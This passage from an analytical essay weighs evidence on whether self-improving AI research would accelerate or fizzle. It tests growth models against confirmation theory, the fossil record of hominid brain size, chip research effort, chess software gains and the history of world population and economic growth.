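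Facts can support a theory even if its author built it to fit them, though some philosophers have concluded that they can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives a counterexample by Howson. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and finds that a certain share are black. The data strongly support the hypothesis that about the same share of all the tickets are black, even though the hypothesis came from those data. But they do so only because there is already good reason to think that the draws were random.

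On John Worrall's account, data that fix a free parameter support the resulting theory only if something else supports its core. In the invented field, a theorist might start with the research equation, see 3-fold growth and set r to 1. If the equation is right, the record is good evidence that r is about 1. But it is no evidence for the equation, because the theorist could have matched any constant rate of growth by adjusting r. A later change in effort would provide a better test. If effort began to double each year instead of tripling, and r were still 1, the growth of efficiency should eventually fall to 2-fold a year. If it stayed at 3-fold, that would be evidence against the equation.

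Bayesian updating has its own difficulty with old evidence. A fact that is already certain has a probability of 1, so updating on it changes nothing. Howson's solution is to use the weights one would have assigned without knowing the fact, but these are hard to assign honestly. A modeller might give r = 1 a high prior weight because AI progress has looked roughly exponential, then update on the same exponential record and count it twice. One partial safeguard is to fit the model to the early part of a record and predict the rest. For example, the logarithmic curve fitted to the first year alone predicts an efficiency of 9 after four years, but the real figure is 81.

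If a forecaster tries many curves on the same record, one may fit by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A forecaster who tries fifty growth curves and publishes the one that fits should therefore also mention the other forty-nine.

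### If none of the curves is right

The weights in the table add up to 100%, so they give no probability to all four theories being wrong. Yudkowsky notes that many important theorems of Bayesian probability do not apply when none of the models being considered resembles reality. Gelman and Shalizi think this is normal, at least in social science, where they say they have never seen a model that came close to including every systematic influence.

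If a modeller divides probability among four growth curves that are all wrong, collecting more data will concentrate the probability on whichever curve makes the data most probable, just as confidently as if that curve were true. That curve may still be a poor guide to the quantity that matters. If two wrong curves are equally close to the truth, the probability can swing between them forever. Adding "none of the above" as a fifth theory does not help much, because nobody can say how probable an unspecified curve makes an observation such as 3-fold growth, and any guess would substantially change the probabilities of the other four.

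Suppose the invented field's efficiency had instead grown 5.2-fold in the first year, then 3.6-fold, 2.5-fold and 1.7-fold. It would still end up at about 81, an average of 3-fold a year. But growth would be slowing, and if that trend continued, efficiency would grow about 1.2-fold in the fifth year and stop growing in the sixth. A modeller who looked only at the average would miss the slowdown, again put 94% on r = 1, and forecast steady growth.

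Gelman and Shalizi's remedy is to check the model against data in a way that it could fail. The modeller uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial histories and compares them with the real one. The modeller compares the first year with the last, because the fitting already matched the averages. Errors that affect all years alike cannot cause such a large drop between those years, and even if the whole factor of 1.2 were an independent error each year, r = 1 would produce a drop that large in fewer than one simulated history in 100,000. The other three curves also fail, including the logarithmic one, which cannot produce 3.6-fold growth in the second year. The modeller learns from these failures that the space needs a curve with a ceiling, without having thought of that curve beforehand.

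When Gelman and Gary King studied the redrawing of American electoral districts, they began with the usual model, in which redrawing shifts the balance between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that this model did not fit the data. Its replacement led them to conclude instead that redrawing mainly reduced bias towards either party.

Passing a check is evidence for a theory only if the check would probably have caught an error. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test severe. Yudkowsky's final step produces a probability distribution over answers, but Gelman and Shalizi do not think Bayesian methods are generally useful for finding the probability that a model is true. A modeller can still combine the two approaches by using weights to compare values of r within the equation and simulated histories to check whether the equation itself is adequate.

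### A template for a refutation statement

A theorist can fill in the left-hand column before looking at the record, or at least before looking at all of it. The right-hand column gives an example, using the invented theory that r is 1.4.

| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Theory | r is 1.4 and keeps that value when AI does the research |
| Record | Four yearly readings of efficiency on a fixed benchmark, with a standard error of a factor of 1.2 |
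| Auxiliary assumptions | Effort tripled each year, according to payrolls and computing bills; growth was steady |
| Refuting result | Average growth below 3.3-fold or above 6.7-fold a year |
| Check on the equation | Yearly growth should not drift steadily up or down |
| Acceptable patch | A corrected effort figure from an independent audit |
| Evidence already used | The theorist had seen the first two years |
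| Effect on the forecast | With 3-fold growth, the chance of acceleration falls from 25% to 5% |

If the theorist can say only that effort grew between 2-fold and 5-fold, then only growth below 1.8-fold or above 14-fold a year would refute the theory, so it rules out very little.

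## Using the evolution of human brains as evidence

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence against a fizzle is the evolution of the human brain. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The later steps of human evolution did not take exponentially longer than the earlier ones.
2. The time natural selection took is a measure of the effort it spent.
3. So the returns on improving brains did not fall steeply on the way to the human level.
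4. If natural selection met no steep rise in difficulty there, engineers should not meet one either.
5. So growth curves on which self-improving AI fizzles out at the human level conflict with history.

### The dates and the skulls

Yudkowsky allows 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million for the step from there to *Homo sapiens*. If each step had taken ten times as long as the last, the second would have taken 32 million years. Palaeoanthropologists now date the oldest *Australopithecus* fossils to about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* to about 2 million and *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000, which makes the intervals roughly 2.2 and 1.7 million years. The second step was shorter than the first on either set of dates, so the tenfold prediction fails badly.

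But this assumes the two steps were equally large, and Yudkowsky admits he simply picked three named fossils. He answers that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace.

Of these, brain size has the best numerical record. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combines 14 studies covering 233 fossils. The trend line rises 3.8-fold in 3.2 million years, but most of the growth came in two periods, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago, with long standstills before each. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses 285 skulls, adjusting for body size, and finds that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones. The two studies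 differ on how smooth the growth was, but neither shows it slowing as brains approached their present size.

Human brains eventually stopped evolving to be larger. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023), the average volume of the braincase rose from about 350 ml in the earliest members of the human line, seven million years ago, to 1,499 ml in the late Stone Age, and has shrunk since.

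Brain volume is also a poor measure of intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) reports that *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall from an Indonesian island, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 ml. Better wiring might explain this, but skulls preserve only the brain's size and rough outer shape. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* (2013) calls even the pattern of surface folds debatable.

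### Returns on brain size

A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky draws the modest conclusion that getting from *Australopithecus* to humans did not take a hundredfold increase in hardware, even with five million years of improvements in wiring. This counts against models in which each linear gain in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

Neuron counts support Hanson. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) puts this at roughly three times the number in gorillas and orangutans. Estimates for the cerebral cortex alone range widely, from 7 to 32 billion, but not nearly enough to account for a hundredfold difference. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014),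 find that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains and stands out only in its total number of neurons. Hanson has said that important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would change his view. These counts reveal none, though they can't rule out differences in wiring.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other things, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know the same effect from lighting. When lamps become more efficient, people may buy so much more light that they spend more on it in total.

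This inference assumes that energy remained equally hard to obtain. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that still constrains other apes, and she has proposed that they did so by cooking. If food energy became easier to obtain, brains could have grown without any improvement in wiring. We could still conclude that extra neurons were worth having, but not that better wiring had made them more valuable.

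It is also unclear why brains stopped growing. Larger heads make childbirth more dangerous, but Yudkowsky doubts that this was a hard limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. He accepts that the returns on brain size, or on intelligence itself, may have levelled off recently. That is a problem for his argument, because they would have levelled off at the human level.

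### Whether time measures effort

The research equation shows how much depends on the second premise. For lack of a better measure, let $A$ be brain volume, and let $R$ be the strength of selection for better brains. If $R$ was constant, steady percentage growth in $A$ means that β is zero, so brains did not get harder to improve. If $R$ also grew steadily, the returns $r$ equal the growth rate of $A$ divided by that of $R$. With Gingerich's trend line, this gives:

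| Rise in selection for better brains over 3.2 million years | Implied r |
|---|---|
| None | Unlimited (β = 0) |
| 2-fold | 1.9 |
| 3.8-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.58 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.19 |

Nobody knows which row is right. Püschel and colleagues conclude that the intensity of selection differed between species and periods, which contradicts the older idea of one constant pressure. Yudkowsky thinks that selection on brains almost certainly grew stronger, because our ancestors' success depended more on their brains as they used them for more things. He even considers a thousandfold increase.

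Gingerich's rates also show that time and effort are only loosely connected. Brain size typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, but the long-term trend was only 0.00011 per generation because most changes cancelled out. If every change had gone in the same direction, the whole increase of about 13 standard deviations would have taken 87 generations, or some 2,200 years. Selection probably couldn't have kept up that pace, but most of the 3.2 million years clearly did not go into making brains larger.

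A year of evolution is also a much bigger search in a larger population, because a population of a million produces a hundred times as many mutations as one of ten thousand.

Yudkowsky's reply relies on the mathematics of how mutations spread. A mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction $s$ has a chance of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of size $N$, and takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

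generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is 875 generations, or around 22,000 years. With an advantage of 0.3%, it takes ten times as long, and the chance of spreading at all falls from 6% to 0.6%. So if each improvement had brought a far smaller advantage than the one before, brain evolution would have almost stopped, however strongly selection had come to focus on brains.

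The weakest point in the argument is that the formula is about fitness, while the conclusion has to be about intelligence. Where the main rivals are other members of the same species, being slightly cleverer can bring a large advantage. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest. Püschel and colleagues say the accelerating growth they found fits a feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language, and any of these could also have turned a small gain in intelligence into a large advantage. The intelligence gained per mutation could therefore have fallen steeply even if the fitness gained did not.

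Another of Yudkowsky's arguments does not depend on dates. If returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with us, just as millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest. But *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that humans wiped out the other members of the human line and occupied the niche that a rival would need. Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, survived until about 40,000 years ago. They shared most of our ancestry, so they are not an independent case of catching up, but we are partly responsible for our present lack of rivals.

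### Culture as a rival explanation

It took many human brains to do what chimpanzees have not done, such as landing on the moon. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture. He gives the example of European explorers who lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over generations, and starved in places where those people lived comfortably. Hanson also gives much of the credit to culture, which let innovations spread without genetic change. Farming, writing and industry all came after the human brain had stopped evolving to be larger, which fits this view.

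Yudkowsky accepts that giving more credit to culture means giving less to brains. But he thinks the two work together, and that chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

Culture could also turn a small improvement in brains into a large gain in ability. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) gives an example based on experiments by Lewis and Laland. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 people before it is lost. At 95% it passes through 20. A commenter on Ngo's post objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the total number of skills in circulation might still rise smoothly.

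If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, our ancestors could cross it only once, and AI systems trained on human writing start out past it. Yudkowsky replies that people may be barely past it, because AIs could copy whole skills from one another instead of describing them in words. But the first 1% of that ability might matter more than the other 99%. He counters that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech had. Fossil skulls cannot settle this question, and the more of human success culture explains, the less the human record shows about the returns on better brains.

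### What evolution was selecting for

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump in AI's impact, but still a weak one. Natural selection favours whatever helps an individual leave more offspring now, so it never favoured chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Individuals also gain little from passing on knowledge, however much their group gains. An ability can change abruptly when it isn't being selected for. AI developers aim at usefulness all along, so Christiano expects them to find the easy improvements early and progress to be smoother.

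A commenter on Ngo's post illustrated this with an imaginary physics student who takes up abstract algebra to do research on relativity. Because of the practice with physics, the student learns algebra much faster than a typical beginner. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on physics beforehand.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers that the jump from apes to humans is still evidence about which designs are possible. A fairly small number of genetic changes made an ape better at a vast range of tasks, so such changes exist, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. He thinks Christiano sets the evolutionary evidence aside because circumstances differ, and then assumes smooth progress by default.

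Yudkowsky is right that such improvements exist, but after decades of searching, developers may have none left to find. He acknowledged in an earlier post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, that this evidence was "a sample size of one" and came from a process very unlike human thought.

Christiano's conclusion also depends on developers not overlooking anything simple and important for long. Ngo gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. He mentioned how the field dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*, and warned that developers may train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow. He also proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys would improve much more smoothly than our ancestors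 did. The commenter expected this, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

Christiano aimed his objection at sudden jumps, but it also weakens the case against a fizzle. Fitting a growth curve requires a figure for effort, and if technological ability was a side effect, nobody can say how much selection went into it.

### From natural selection to engineering

Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, because half a wheel is of little use to an animal. But engineers can imagine the finished design and work backwards. Yudkowsky therefore expects any given improvement to be easier for engineers than for natural selection, though selection began hundreds of millions of years earlier.

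He imagines that engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This would astonish him, since evolution needed far longer for the first part, and human intelligence looks like a small addition to what chimpanzees already have. But he admits it is possible, because engineering could be much easier than evolution up to *Homo erectus* and only slightly easier after that. He considers such a kink improbable because there is no evidence for it, so the fourth premise rests on an assumption about how regular the curves are.

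Engineers also need not follow the route evolution took. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a language model, and MuZero, a program that learned board games and Atari games, as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better at a wide variety of tasks. Neither system resembles any stage of human ancestry, so it is unclear which stage of AI development the hominid record would apply to.

There is also no known way to convert evolutionary effort into engineering effort. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of $10^5$, $10^{10}$ or $10^{25}$.

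### Seeing only the successes

The fact that humans evolved intelligence might not be evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve, because only a species that evolved it can ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on one in $10^{1000}$. In both, everyone who looks back at their species' history finds that intelligence evolved.

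Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone who exists. Only 1% of people would be in those rooms after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more people. This cancels the first effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

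Self-indication favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, by a factor of about $10^{1000}$, almost regardless of the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. They therefore also look for evidence that counts under self-sampling alone.

Some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve comes from other animals, because observer selection guarantees only that it evolved in our own line. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use. Getting from the first nervous systems to a crow therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck, unless the luck lay in a feature that all these animals inherited. But no other surviving line reached the human level,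 so we lack this kind of evidence for the last stretch, from animals like these to humans.

Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but in the successful runs each takes around a quarter of an hour. A lock that normally takes a million years would also take about that long in a successful run. Evenly spaced steps in our past are therefore no evidence that the steps were equally hard.

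Timing does limit how many hard steps there were, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the earth stays habitable. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If success takes $n$ hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish as early as we did is about

$$\left(\frac{4.5}{5.6}\right)^{n}$$

This probability is about one in five for seven steps and three in ten billion for a hundred. Observer selection could therefore hide a few very hard steps that each needed such luck, but not hundreds.

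Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Yudkowsky considers the time since *Australopithecus* too short for even one. But the last hard step may come just before observers appear, so the model allows for one in our recent past.

### Which curves the record excludes

| Growth curve | Verdict | Auxiliary assumptions |
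|---|---|---|
| Every gain as large as that from *Australopithecus* to humans takes a hundred times the hardware | Excluded | Brain volume or neuron number measures hardware to within a factor of ten or so |
| Every equal gain in intelligence takes ten times as much selection | Excluded only conditionally | The two fossil steps were about equal; selection on brains did not grow roughly tenfold; gains in fitness track gains in intelligence |
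| Hundreds of steps to the human level each needed extraordinary luck | Excluded | Hard steps came in sequence, each with a constant chance per year |
| One very improbable step lies just below the human level | Not excluded | None |
| Returns collapse just above the human level | Not tested | Exclusion would need a rule against unexplained bends |
| Returns rise as minds improve | Neither shown nor excluded | Support would need evidence that selection on brains did not intensify |

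The fifth row matters most for Yudkowsky's conclusion. Human evolution has only reached the human level, so it offers no direct evidence about what happens above it. To rule out a fizzle there, he has to assume that the difficulty curve does not steepen just above that level. That is reasonable if humans merely happened to be at this level when they started building computers, but less reasonable if brains stopped growing because the benefits of more intelligence no longer outweighed its drawbacks.

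## Using chips, chess programs and world economic growth as evidence

Chip makers report their research spending, chess programs have ratings, and historians have estimated the world's population and output over thousands of years. If these records measure effort as well as progress, they should test a growth curve better than the evolution of brains does, since nobody recorded how strongly natural selection acted on brains.

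### Chips and the people who design them

Yudkowsky claims that Moore's Law rules out any regular increase in the difficulty of chip design steep enough to stop AI designers, because such an increase would have kept human engineers from making exponential progress. The difficulty could still rise sharply just as AIs took over, but he thinks that would be a miraculous coincidence.

Yudkowsky's claim holds if the engineers' effort stayed constant. In the research equation, chip density $A$ grows at a rate of $R^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. With constant effort $R$, growth is exponential only if $\beta$ is zero, and then the returns to research, $r$, are infinite. If effort also grows, and growth is steady, $r$ equals the growth rate of density divided by that of effort. A field with an $r$ of 0.5 therefore still shows exponential progress if its research effort grows twice as fast as its output, even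 though AI designers in that field would slow down. The claim is therefore wrong as a general rule, and the chip record supports it only if effort grew more slowly than density.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured the effort. They divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, and found that keeping up Moore's Law took more than 18 times as many as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about every two years throughout. Between 1971 and 2014 it therefore rose about three million-fold, which gives

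$$r = \frac{\ln 3{,}000{,}000}{\ln 18} \approx 5.2$$

Their baseline sets λ to 1, meaning that researchers do not duplicate one another's work, so β is about 0.2. If $r$ had been 1, eighteen times the effort would have made chips eighteen times as dense. They became three million times as dense, and no plausible error in counting researchers could explain the difference. Yudkowsky made a rougher version of this comparison in 2013, and quoted Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

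Bloom and colleagues found that ideas are getting harder to find in every field they studied. This means only that β is above zero. Automated research slows down only if β is above λ, so the finding by itself doesn't show that progress would fizzle. Their β is about 0.2 for chip density, about 2 for American agriculture and about 3 for the American economy. With λ at 1, $r$ is about 5 for chips, 0.5 for farming and 0.3 for the economy. Output per researcher fell quickly in chip research because the number of researchers rose so fast, even though difficulty rose less with each advance there than elsewhere. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes their general conclusion but calls Moore's Law perhaps their most compelling evidence.

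With an $r$ of 5.2, progress could accelerate even if the feedback from chips to research were fairly weak. If AIs design the chips, doubling density doesn't have to double their research effort. Raising it by about 14% would be enough, since $2^{1/5.2}$ is about 1.14.

Human designers also benefited from better chips, which a count of researchers doesn't include. If computing power has a weight of $w$ in research effort and people have a weight of $1-w$, and each designer's computing power rose as fast as density, then effort grew by about $6.7 + 35w$ percent a year. With equal weights, $r$ falls from 5.2 to 1.4, and it drops below 1 if $w$ is above 0.8. A weight that high seems implausible for the 1970s, though perhaps not for the design of a modern processor.

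The weakest assumption is that AI could expand everything the spending bought. Chip research uses test factories and expensive machines as well as thought. If AIs supply only the thought, and more thought can't easily replace the machines, progress can stall at any value of $r$. So the chip record rules out curves on which the difficulty of the work would have stopped AI designers who had everything human engineers had, but it does not show that AI designers would have enough factories.

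Yudkowsky also wondered whether Intel adjusted its research budget to keep chips on the schedule the industry expected. If so, density could have risen smoothly even if the difficulty of increasing it varied, because the company would have spent more whenever the work got harder. Yearly figures for effort could reveal this pattern, which an average over 43 years cannot show.

### Chess programs and the share due to software

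The history of chess programs can be used to test a different theory, that AI progress comes almost entirely from faster hardware. If this were true, there could be no software intelligence explosion, because progress would end when the stock of hardware stopped growing.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Yudkowsky puts Deep Blue's Elo rating at around 2,700 and its speed at 11.8 billion arithmetic operations per second. He compares it with Deep Rybka 3, a program from about a decade later, which was rated 3,202 on an ordinary desktop chip at 2.4 billion operations per second. A lead of 500 points means an expected score of about 95%, so on these figures the newer program was far stronger with about a fifth of the computing speed.

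The estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computing power adds. If it adds 60, Rybka's extra points equal about 8.4 doublings and the smaller machine accounts for another 2.3, so chess software would have become about 1,600 times as efficient. If a doubling adds 100 points, the figure is only about 160.

Neither hardware figure is reliable. The figure for Deep Blue omits the 480 custom chess chips that did most of its searching. The figure for Rybka matches the clock speed of a single core, but the desktop chip had four, each able to perform several operations per tick. The ratings are not quite comparable either, since Deep Blue's reputation comes from a few games against people, while Rybka's rating on a Swedish list for chess computers comes from 1,251 games. Running one program on both old and new machines, as *Benchmarking an old chess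 engine on new hardware* does, would be better because any difference in results must then come from the hardware.

Grace's 2013 study covered chess and five other domains, including logic puzzles and scheduling problems. She found that software gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software accounted for between a third and a half of total progress. This refutes the theory that hardware produced nearly all the progress. It also conflicts with a rule of thumb in Yudkowsky's report from the same year, that people are usually better off with modern algorithms on a ten-year-old computer than with old algorithms on a modern one. If hardware contributed at least as much as software, the old algorithms on the modern computer would usually do as well or better.

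Grace found that most improvements were small and that progress was fairly smooth on the scale of years. This counts against theories in which software stagnates for decades and then makes a sudden, large improvement, at least for programs that people improve. It is only weak evidence about what would happen if AIs did the research.

Estimating $r$ from software gains requires a measure of effort, and nobody has a good one for chess. Many of the programmers were hobbyists who didn't record their hours. After some programs became open source, anyone could freely borrow their ideas, and Yudkowsky thinks progress was especially fast from then on. Developers also use computing power to choose between versions, by having them play thousands of games. Suppose chess software became twice as efficient every year. If effort means programmers' hours and these grew by 10% a year, $r$ is about 7. If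 effort is mainly computing power for test games, and this doubled every year, $r$ is 1. The same record is therefore consistent with both sharp acceleration and steady growth.

The split between software and hardware gains may also be misleading, because some algorithms are useless until computers are fast enough to run them, and faster computers let developers test more ideas. If this is why software gains were about as large as hardware gains in such different fields, some of the software gains depended on better hardware. Those gains would not occur in a software intelligence explosion if hardware stopped improving.

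### The hyperbola that ended in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world's population is a little over eight billion.

On a simple hyperbola, population multiplied by the number of years left is constant. About 3 billion people were alive in 1960, with 67 years to go, so the product is about 200 billion. The curve then predicts:

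| Year | Years left | Predicted population | Actual population | Predicted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 67 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | just under 2% |
| 1990 | 37 | 5.4 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 27 | 7.5 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 7 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 15% | 1% |

Someone who tracked only the population would have seen nothing wrong with the hyperbola for thirty years, but the growth rate showed the problem much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, while the hyperbola required it to keep rising. The population was still on the curve in 1990 only because it had earlier grown faster than predicted.

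The fit failed because families in richer and better-educated societies chose to have fewer children. For most of history, better technology had produced more food, which let more children survive. After the 1960s, technology kept improving but population growth slowed.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in 1993 that makes it possible to say which part of the theory failed. Ord summarises his finding that, over the last million years, population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. Kremer explained this with two links. More people have more ideas, and an idea can benefit everyone, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population $L$. Better technology then feeds more people. If population rises as technology to the power $m$, then

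$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = cL, \qquad \frac{1}{L}\frac{dL}{dt} = m\,cL, \qquad \frac{dL}{dt} = m\,c\,L^{2}$$

and the last equation is a hyperbola. When richer families stopped having more children, the second link broke. The first could still hold, because people may go on producing ideas without their ideas producing more people.

Kremer also had evidence for the first link that didn't come from fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the rest of the world and from one another. If more people have more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology. When European ships reconnected them some ten thousand years later, their levels of technology ranked as predicted, with Eurasia and Africa first and Tasmania last. But this compares only a few regions, which also differed in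 their crops and animals.

The forecast's failure refuted the claim that population growth depends only on population size, since population has risen 2.7-fold since 1960 while its growth rate has halved. It also refuted the assumption that families would keep having more children as food became more plentiful. It did not refute the idea that more researchers make faster progress. This matters for AI because software could restore the link from faster progress to more researchers without depending on birth rates. A company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers.

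However, the simplest version of the first link doesn't fit recent data well. If technology improved at a rate proportional to population, it would now be improving 2.7 times as fast as in 1960, but productivity growth in the United States has slowed. Kremer's mechanism can still hold if ideas also get harder to find, which means adding a β above zero.

Once the equation includes β, the long acceleration before 1960 is no longer evidence that $r$ is above 1. When farmland is fixed and its owners receive a third of output, a doubling of technology lets the population grow eightfold before people are back at subsistence, so $m$ is 3. Growth accelerates if $m$ times $r$ is above 1, so an $r$ of just over a third is enough. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern economy imply an $r$ of about a third. If the number of AI researchers only doubles with each doubling of efficiency, $m$ is 1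 and $r$ must be above 1 for growth to accelerate. Population growth could therefore have accelerated for millennia with an $r$ too low for automated research to accelerate.

Ord defends hyperbolas by arguing that they only have to fit over a limited range. This is fair, since exponential curves also fail outside a limited range. But a forecaster who relies on this defence needs to say beforehand where the range ends, or no missed date could count against the model.

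### Jumps or a smooth acceleration

Hanson reads the same history as a series of modes of steady exponential growth separated by sudden jumps, and he bases his outside view on those jumps. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson lists four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded from the gaps between them that another jump was perhaps already overdue, and would be substantially overdue in a century.

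Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled very roughly every 230,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250 times with farming and about 60 times with industry. Applying the same factors to today's 15 years gives a next doubling time of three weeks to three months. In 2008 Hanson gave a range of a week to a month, and Yudkowsky reports a range of a month to a year from Hanson's 1998 work. Yudkowsky does not think anyone should be able to know this much about the next growth mode from so little history. He is right that two ratios are weak evidence, and the method does not show that a third speed-up must be of similar size. The theory is still testable, because a century without a new mode would count against it.

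In 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, fitted a single accelerating process with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. A shock changes the level of output, and the level affects later growth, so a century of unusually high output can bring all later growth forward. The model therefore gives a range of dates for when output becomes infinite. The median is 2047, which Roodman took as a sign of instability, not as a literal forecast.

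A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* pointed out that Roodman's model treats each period's shock as independent of the last, although slow periods tend to follow slow periods. Since growth has been slow for about forty years, the commenter would add at least 20 to 40 years to the forecast. The commenter also suspected that population growth had driven the past acceleration and would not do so again. The model cannot represent this because output is its only variable.

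Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, objected in 2020 that most of the data for the distant past are guesses. Estimates of early output are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed subsistence income. Published figures for world population range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC, so average annual growth over those five thousand years could have been anywhere from -0.01% to 0.06%. Such figures give no real support to a curve in which growth sped up gradually throughout the farming era.

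Even if we accept the estimates Kremer used, growth did not accelerate gradually. Population grew by about 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC and by only 0.04% a year in the first thousand AD, even though there were several times as many people. Garfinkel thought the evidence fitted a few distinct transitions at least as well as a smooth hyperbola. If so, the case for continuous acceleration rests mainly on one event, the Industrial Revolution.

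This leaves Hanson's theory and Roodman's standing side by side. They disagree most about growth between the transitions, where the data are worst.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of a take-off in modern American statistics. By an economic singularity he means growth above 20% a year. In his model, a slowly growing workforce and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce output together. If their elasticity of substitution is above 1, producers shift towards information capital as it improves, until output is proportional to the amount of capital times its productivity. Because the economy also produces the capital, growth then speeds up. Its rate is

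$$g_Y = h + s\,\frac{Y}{K}$$

where $h$ is the yearly improvement in capital's productivity, $s$ is the share of output that people invest and $Y/K$ is output per unit of capital, which itself grows at the rate $h$. For example, let $h$ be 10%, $s$ be 20% and $Y/K$ start at 0.5. Growth is 20% at first, 30% after seven years and 50% after fourteen.

This is not an intelligence explosion, because AI does not improve AI. Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth can also take decades to take off. In Nordhaus's simulation, it takes about 70 years with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year.

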